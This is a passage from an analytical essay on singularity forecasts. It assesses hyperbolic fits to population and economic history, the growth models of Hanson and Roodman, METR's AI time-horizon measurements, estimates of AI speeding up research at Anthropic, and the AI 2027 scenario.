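n = A − ln(2027 − t)/ln α,

where A is another constant. Differentiating gives the milestone rate,

dn/dt = (1/ln α)/(2027 − t),

which is a hyperbola with the same blow-up date as population. Korotayev concludes that both are aspects of a single process, in which more people produce more inventions and the inventions support more people.

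Fomin's mathematics is correct, but the constant factor by which population grows between milestones follows from the two hyperbolas, so it does not independently confirm that they are connected. On Panov's list, the time left before the blow-up date shrinks by a factor of about 2.67 from each milestone to the next. If population is inversely proportional to that time, it must grow by the same factor.

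Bellina and colleagues say it is a mistake to treat the hyperbolic patterns in population and milestones as one process. The hyperbola describes the total number of people but the rate at which milestones occur, and the total number of milestones grows much more slowly. The models also differ, because population growth involves only pairs of people, whereas milestones can come from combinations of any size. This shows that similar curves can have different causes, but it doesn't rule out Korotayev's explanation for human history, since inventions and population can still influence each other even if different equations describe them.

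But his explanation can't cover the whole list. The first mammals and flowering plants appeared before there were people to invent anything, so the size of the human population could not have affected them. Korotayev himself thinks the fits probably gave such similar dates through a "very high degree of coincidence".

### From evolution to AI

To apply the milestone curve to AI, we need a reason to think that whatever sped up the earlier milestones will also speed up AI. A close fit is not enough. The lists combine mutations, an asteroid impact, religious movements and inventions, and no known cause connects them all. The acceleration may also not be universal. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) distinguishes the history of life and society from the evolution of the universe, which slowed down for billions of years.

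Modis answers the objection that asteroids and inventions don't belong in the same list by pointing out that the curve hardly changes if he drops all the milestones before humans. But this also means that billions of years of biological evolution add almost nothing to the forecast. Only the last few centuries of the record could help to date a singularity, and for those we have direct measurements of population, production and research.

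Direct measurements of technology don't necessarily show a hyperbola either. Bellina and colleagues applied their combination model to US patents, which officials label with codes for the technologies each patent uses. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, with no blow-up date. In the model, the growth is exponential because new patents are combinations of codes, and the number of codes grew only at a steady pace until 1980. Inventions lead to a blow-up only if they quickly become ingredients for further inventions.

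AI might meet this condition, since researchers can use AI systems to develop better ones. But the dates of past milestones, such as the first mammals and the fall of Rome, can't show whether each generation of AI speeds up the next by enough to keep the process accelerating. That requires evidence about AI research.

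## World economic output: forecasts from long-run growth

Economic output is the total value of the goods and services that people produce. Its growth rate is roughly the sum of two others:

growth of output = growth of population + growth of output per person.

Until about 1800, output per person barely grew, because better technology mostly led to more people. Since then, new technology, more machinery and better institutions have raised output per person many times over. Economic output is therefore a social trend that partly reflects technology. Three well-known forecasts extrapolate from its long-run history, each using a different kind of curve.

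### A shared date for population, output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for a common blow-up date in world population, world output and six stock-market indices. They began with the logistic equation for a population p, but let the ceiling K rise as people invented better ways to support themselves:

dp/dt = rp(K − p), with K proportional to a power of p greater than 1.

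Once K is far above p, the −p hardly matters and growth is hyperbolic. Johansen and Sornette call the blow-up date the critical time.

A plain curve of this kind gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for two American share indices. Johansen and Sornette thought these dates unreliable, so they added oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. The new curve had seven adjustable parameters, and its best fit to population gave 2056. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, adding or dropping a few points at either end. Seven versions gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. The eighth, which stopped in 1970 and so came closest to a hindcast, gave a significantly different result.

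The agreement between the series that Johansen and Sornette studied is less impressive than it looks. The world output data did not single out a date, because the curve fitted satisfactorily with each of the three they tried, 2040, 2050 and 2060. The Dow Jones share index gave 2053, but only after they had discarded most of the fits because the parameters were unlike those they had found before stock-market crashes.

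They also used the Dow curve to forecast that the index would be at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026, though they warned against trusting the curve close to the critical time. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, above 40,000 in May 2024 and above 50,000 in February 2026.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real systems always round off a mathematical singularity, and that 80 years was only 4% of the period they studied. But 80 years is longer than the 51 years between their paper and the date they forecast, so this defence makes the date very hard to test.

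### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to 2000, mostly by the economic historian Brad De Long. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for the exponential model.

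In his preferred model, an old economy x and a new economy y combine as

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

The economy switches to the faster mode suddenly if *a* is large and gradually if *a* is small. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land, and at 0.094 for the move to industry.

He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. To estimate the next doubling time, he assumed that the next speed-up would be as large as one of the previous three:

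| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if this speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | n/a | n/a |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 155-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

For example, 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing by 145 gives 2.3 weeks. The 6.3 years is the doubling time the industrial mode would reach on its own. The world economy has never doubled that fast, and in this model it was still in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode in 2000.

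The three answers are similar, but they come from only three speed-ups, one of which compares brains with economies. They also depend on the model. When Hanson added the modes together, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, and he found this mode hard to interpret. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson assumed that the industrial growth mode would end after multiplying output by the same factor as an earlier mode. His preferred model gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, two of which had already passed. A different way of counting the doublings of output gave 2067, 2075 or 2120.

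Hanson also ran a hindcast with data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

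### Roodman's random model

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, returned to continuous acceleration but allowed for chance. Without the random part, his equation for output y is approximately

(1/y)(dy/dt) = syᴮ,

where s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and output reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0. If g is the current growth rate, the time left is

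1/(Bg).

Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data since 10,000 BCE. In the full model, random shocks have lasting effects because a shock that enlarges the economy also makes it grow faster afterward. Simulating many possible futures therefore gives a range of blow-up dates, with a median of 2047.

If we ignore the shocks, a blow-up in 2047 would have required output to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It was growing by about 3%, which would put the blow-up about 60 years after 2019. The median date is so early because the model relies on thousands of years of acceleration and treats the slower growth of recent decades largely as the result of negative shocks.

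Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1700 and comparing its predictions with output in 1820. The model gave only about a 10% chance of output that high. He reported this result in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate bursts, which his smooth equation doesn't describe.

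### Output before 1800 is mostly guesswork

Garfinkel's main objection is that the early data are too poor to show steady acceleration. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so De Long estimated it from population, using an assumed relationship between population growth and income. A curve fitted to his early figures is therefore largely a curve fitted to population, and the population estimates are rough. Even in the 1970s, according to Garfinkel, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Hanson agrees, in *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

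When Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, B could have been anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, so the data could not rule out ordinary exponential growth. Another participant in the discussion thought a comparison over longer periods was more informative. If output grew fivefold from year 0 to 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by

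5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000,

which is far more than anyone believes. Growth must then have been slower before year 0. But if output only doubled between year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. The evidence for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution therefore depends heavily on how large the world economy was in Roman times.

Garfinkel thinks growth probably had different causes in different eras. Foragers who moved around could not accumulate much property, whereas farmers could clear land and breed better animals. For the Industrial Revolution, he cites Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages and so made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned cheap coal. In this account, people wanted the technology because of wages and trade, so the social and technological causes can't be separated.

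Roodman answers that growth need not rise in exact proportion to output, since any B above 0 leads to a blow-up. He adds that a history of separate bursts doesn't imply slower growth ahead, because Hanson used those bursts to predict an even faster-growing economy. Karnofsky (2021), in *A note on historical economic growth*, similarly argues that advanced technology could still cause explosive growth if the theory of continuous acceleration is wrong. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on what the technology can do, and its date can no longer be read from the historical curve.

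### Steady growth and the missing researchers

The hyperbola also fits leading economies poorly. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century, without speeding up as the economy became many times larger. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, though he accepts that this time may be different.

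According to growth economists, falling birth rates weakened the feedback between population and invention, because richer societies no longer produced proportionally more potential researchers. AI could restore this feedback if machines can do research, because a richer society could build more machines. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a similar loop for the whole economy. If machines can replace workers, more machines produce more output, which people can use to build more machines.

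Whether growth would accelerate depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of A = cR/Aᵝ,

as in the earlier model of chip research. In the long run, each 1% increase in R raises A by 1/β%, which economists call the return to research. If machines do all the research and R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

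growth rate of A = cA¹⁻ᵝ.

Growth accelerates if β is below 1, which means the return to research is above 1. If β is above 1, progress slows even though machines do all the work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a knife-edge assumption. Suppose a 1% increase in the number of machines raises output by α%. If α is even slightly below 1, each extra machine adds less than the last, and growth from building machines alone eventually fades.

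But technology would be improving too. If people reinvest a constant share of output in machines and spend another constant share on automated research, growth accelerates when

α + 1/β > 1.

If α is 0.8, the return to research only has to exceed 0.2 for growth to be explosive, so α doesn't have to be exactly 1. But machines must do most of the work in both production and research, and people must keep investing in them.

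### Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI could keep improving itself quickly enough to cause an intelligence explosion. He says an explosion requires intelligence to grow exponentially or faster until machines are far beyond people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence.

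He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new medicines approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip research has also become much less productive. Progress can still accelerate if research effort grows fast enough. The chip figures give a β of about 0.2, and therefore a return to research of about 5, so progress in chips would accelerate if each 1% improvement increased research effort by more than 0.2%.

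Thorstad's other objections concern whether it would. Harris's summary of the paper explains that progress in AI needs many components, and the slowest could hold back the rest. Hardware also improves much faster than the results people get from it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, without making computers 33 million times as intelligent. In areas such as chess and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains.

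The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence produces at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. One of his examples was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability let him design a computer when most people could not. Thorstad replies that the example shows at most that the claim holds at one point, while an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every step.

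A reader of the summary objected that standard growth models still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can turn output into more AI workers. The reply was that Thorstad was writing about intelligence, not the economy. He can therefore be right about machines far more intelligent than people even if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. He places the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, but he does not estimate how strong the feedback is.

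### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made such an estimate. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

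For the first factor, they assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Its past relationship with computing power gave 6.5 for the third factor. The second must therefore exceed

1/6.5 ≈ 0.15,

so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

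The best available estimate is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at its developer, Anthropic, have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and

ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09.

Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect to grow as AI improves.

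The comparison also depends on how quickly algorithms are improving, and the paper cites very different estimates. The table keeps the other assumptions the same:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9% would be enough to reach the threshold, so the calculation is too uncertain to show that AI progress is below it. Two of its authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

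Bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback later. Some recent algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so better algorithms might achieve little without more computing power. AI might speed up only part of the work, and if a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further improvement can at most double its speed.

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could improve rapidly at tasks that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving much less at others. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8%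 over the next three years.

### World growth in 2025 and 2026

The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy grew by slightly over 3% in 2025 and forecast growth of about 3% for 2026. Hanson's preferred model implies growth of about 5.5% by 2020 and slightly more in 2026. Growth would have to be nearly 9% a year by now to follow a smooth path to Roodman's median date of 2047.

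World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, when population was growing by about 2%. Population growth has since fallen to about 0.8%, which accounts for roughly half of the slowdown in output, and slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. AI has not yet visibly offset either decline.

Current growth figures are much weaker evidence against a sudden new growth mode, because world output would show almost no sign of one in advance. In Hanson's hypothetical example, the new mode would first become noticeable in 2041. In 2040 it would raise the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual level, turning growth of 3% into about 3.01%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

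## Measured AI progress since 2023 and the dates drawn from it

World output would give little warning of a sudden new growth mode, so forecasters who think one is near look for signs of it in AI itself. They most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon has grown exponentially so far, so getting a date from it requires choosing a threshold.

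### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A much harder one, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates.

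AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. Longer tasks are usually harder for AI as well, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

They also calculated an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a system with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed at just over a third of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

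The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the system works on it. METR explains on its page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work.

The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelance contractor in the first week. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

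### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured some of the leading systems again:

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
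| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizon for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to about 4.9, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Two months later METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had too few tasks that were hard enough. Of the 31 tasks in the set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

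The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the tasks. These figures are from before the March correction, which would make the recent doubling times slightly longer:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the recent trend steeper. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so another reasonable set could have given a different doubling time.

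The 89-day figure probably overstates the pace for another reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading systems passed through most of this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025. After that, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

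Uncertainty about the human times has less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. He couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time too.

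The trend is much slower when AI systems have to answer questions without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes under this condition, and that horizons of this kind have doubled about once a year since 2019.

Like Walsh, Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that without a proper scale for AI capability, nobody can establish that it is growing exponentially. Hours of human work are at least a unit people understand. But the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes supports his point, because equal ratios of time there don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty.

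### The Epoch index and METR's harder tasks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful check because it doesn't rely on timing people. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI progress and found that three of them had accelerated, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier for developers to train systems on them. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

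The index and the time horizon have risen together. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available systems can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the rule still holds for tasks longer than METR could measure reliably.

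*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the AI systems were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

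### From 16 hours to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long as 16 hours, and

log₂ 125 ≈ 7,

so the horizon would have to double seven times. The dates below count from May 2026, when METR published the Mythos measurement.

| Doubling time | Seven doublings take | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |
| Four months | 2.3 years | September 2028 |
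| 196 days | 3.75 years | Early 2030 |

The choice of doubling time changes the date by two years, and an error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than 16 hours, the date would be about five months later at the four-month rate. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, so that horizon would need nine doublings instead of seven, which would take eight more months at the same rate.

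Reaching a 2,000-hour horizon would not be a singularity. An exponential trend does not change at that point, and people chose the figure because it is the length of a working year. A system with that horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length. Its ability would also have been shown mainly on self-contained technical problems with clear goals, whereas METR points out that most jobs involve other people and are not scored automatically.

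Such a system would be unreliable, but it would work very fast and be cheap to copy, so it could be worth a great deal to a company. But progress would become self-sustaining only if AI made research more productive quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and results on METR's new tasks suggest that AI is still poor at this kind of judgement.

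### What AI does inside the laboratories

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI can do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remained central to its research.

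Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of this gap comes from differences in how long the humans took. METR's contractors are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, probably because real work is messier. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings. If each doubling takes four months and AI improves at the same rate on both, it would reach any given level on real work 20 months later than on the tests.

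Naam doubts that they do. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. But OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show faster progress. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is close to or faster than METR's long-run trend.

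Both results could be right if AI's ability to occasionally complete long tasks is improving faster than its reliability on short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as they learned what works. The slower growth in reliability matters for forecasts of automated research because someone has to find and fix the failures.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

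Success rates show how much work AI can take on, but not how much this speeds up research. METR tried to measure the speedup directly at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They published their conclusions on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The main evidence that could be published was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this share was very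 uncertain.

By September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times at that point, and that a later estimate was about 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

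METR's central figures still don't amount to a doubling due to AI alone. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that rise, then AI multiplied the pace by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Using the ends of METR's range instead of 1.9 gives 1.4 to 2.4, so a doubling is possible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

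Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and completing some tasks faster doesn't speed up a whole company 12-fold, because experiments still need computing power and researchers have to wait for the results.

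The acceleration has other possible explanations. METR acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, showed that the data also fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump would make the recent rate a poor guide to the next year. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

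Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their own research.

The difference greatly affects the projected dates. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. If five points still equal one doubling of the horizon, the doubling time fell from about four months to about two. Seven doublings from May 2026 would then take about 14 months, until July 2027.

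### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and causes an intelligence explosion. According to Naam, the scenario forecasts that by late 2026 AI will complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it will complete ones that take them more than a year.

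The scenario used a curve that was steeper than an exponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many take

4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

A small, steady acceleration is enough to give a technological trend a blow-up date. As in von Foerster's population equation, that date depends on how the growth rate changes, which is much harder to measure than growth.

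In August 2025 the forecast in *AI 2027* seemed to be failing. METR had just measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, but the forecast curve reached four hours by the end of the year. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion, called this strong evidence against the curve. Another pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench by the end of August, but the best score so far was about 75%.

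Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also thought that AI might progress faster and reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was only about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

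Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than *AI 2027* had predicted. But AI has not reached the scenario's next step, a month of full-time work. That is about 167 hours, more than four times even Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast to a later date. But after METR's report on Anthropic, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The measured time horizon had grown throughout, but the evidence about whether its growth was speeding up had changed, and a few new models can change that evidence a lot.

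Other forecasters are less certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report after paying too little attention to earlier evidence. Mother Jones reports that even within the AI safety community, most people expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away. The dates also refer to different events, since a forecast of when AI research will be fully automated doesn't give a date for the intelligence explosion that automation might lead to.

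### A forecast that this wave of AI has already peaked

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They modelled AI as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each wave of progress since 1950:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp[−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ]).

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. Their main data were the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third wave, based on deep learning, had its midpoint in 2024, and they expected it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough. A second dataset, the number of AI papers on a large research archive from 2008 to 2023, gave similar dates.

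The model fitted the number of AI systems with an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.945 for an exponential. But it had ten adjustable parameters, including three midpoints, so it could follow past ups and downs much more easily than an exponential could. Jin and colleagues fitted all the data up to 2023 and didn't test whether a fit to earlier years would have predicted later ones. Their data also ended before the third wave's midpoint, when estimates of a ceiling are least reliable.

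Such a fit can be far off. For papers on computers and language, the model put the fastest growth in early 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT.

A bigger problem is that the number of systems doesn't measure how capable they are. Developers could release fewer well-known systems each year while each one improved on the last by more than before. METR's horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026, after the supposed peak. This is evidence against concluding from the forecast that AI capability was already past its fastest growth. It doesn't refute the forecast for the number of systems, which isn't predicted to decline for about another ten years.

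The idea of overlapping S-curves is more plausible than the dates. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes how this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern may come from the way OpenAI measured it.

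If the graph is right, one source of progress stalled for years, and the time horizon still grew from minutes to hours because developers improved the later stages of training and taught models to reason at length. New methods took over from old ones, as Jin and colleagues would expect, but this happened within what they treated as a single wave. To predict when that wave will end, they would also need to know how many more such methods developers will find.

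## The view that a singularity would be a change in society as a whole

Time horizons and capability indices measure AI systems, but some writers think a singularity would be a change in how a whole society works, with better machines as only one part of it. On that view, forecasters have to measure more than AI, and the singularity may already have happened. The economist Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with the statistician Cosma Shalizi that it happened during the long nineteenth century, usually dated from 1789 to 1914. He doubts people will again see a change as large and fast as the one in work and freedom during that period.

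Other writers expect the change in this century and have tried to explain how it would come about.

### Doing more with less

*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2007), describes a "socio-technological singularity". Heylighen argues that when firms or groups compete, the one that gets more from the same resources tends to win, and the others have to copy it or disappear, so efficiency keeps rising. He calls this process "ephemeralization", a term he takes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. The process speeds itself up, because people who spend less effort on food and transport have more time for research.

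His most dramatic example is the speed of sending information. A courier who takes a month to deliver a letter of 10,000 bytes carries

80,000 bits ÷ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 0.03 bits a second.

The telegraph carried about 3 bits a second, data links of the 1960s carried 300, and the best optical fibres of 2007 carried billions. Heylighen estimates the total increase at about 100 billion-fold in 200 years.

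The first step in this series depends on how many letters the courier carries. A courier with 100 letters would have matched the telegraph's 3 bits a second, so the telegraph's real improvement was a shorter delay. The later figures show faster-than-exponential growth, since the doubling time fell from about 18 years between the first telegraphs and the 1960s to about two years after that. But there are too few points to tell whether the growth was hyperbolic or switched to a faster exponential.

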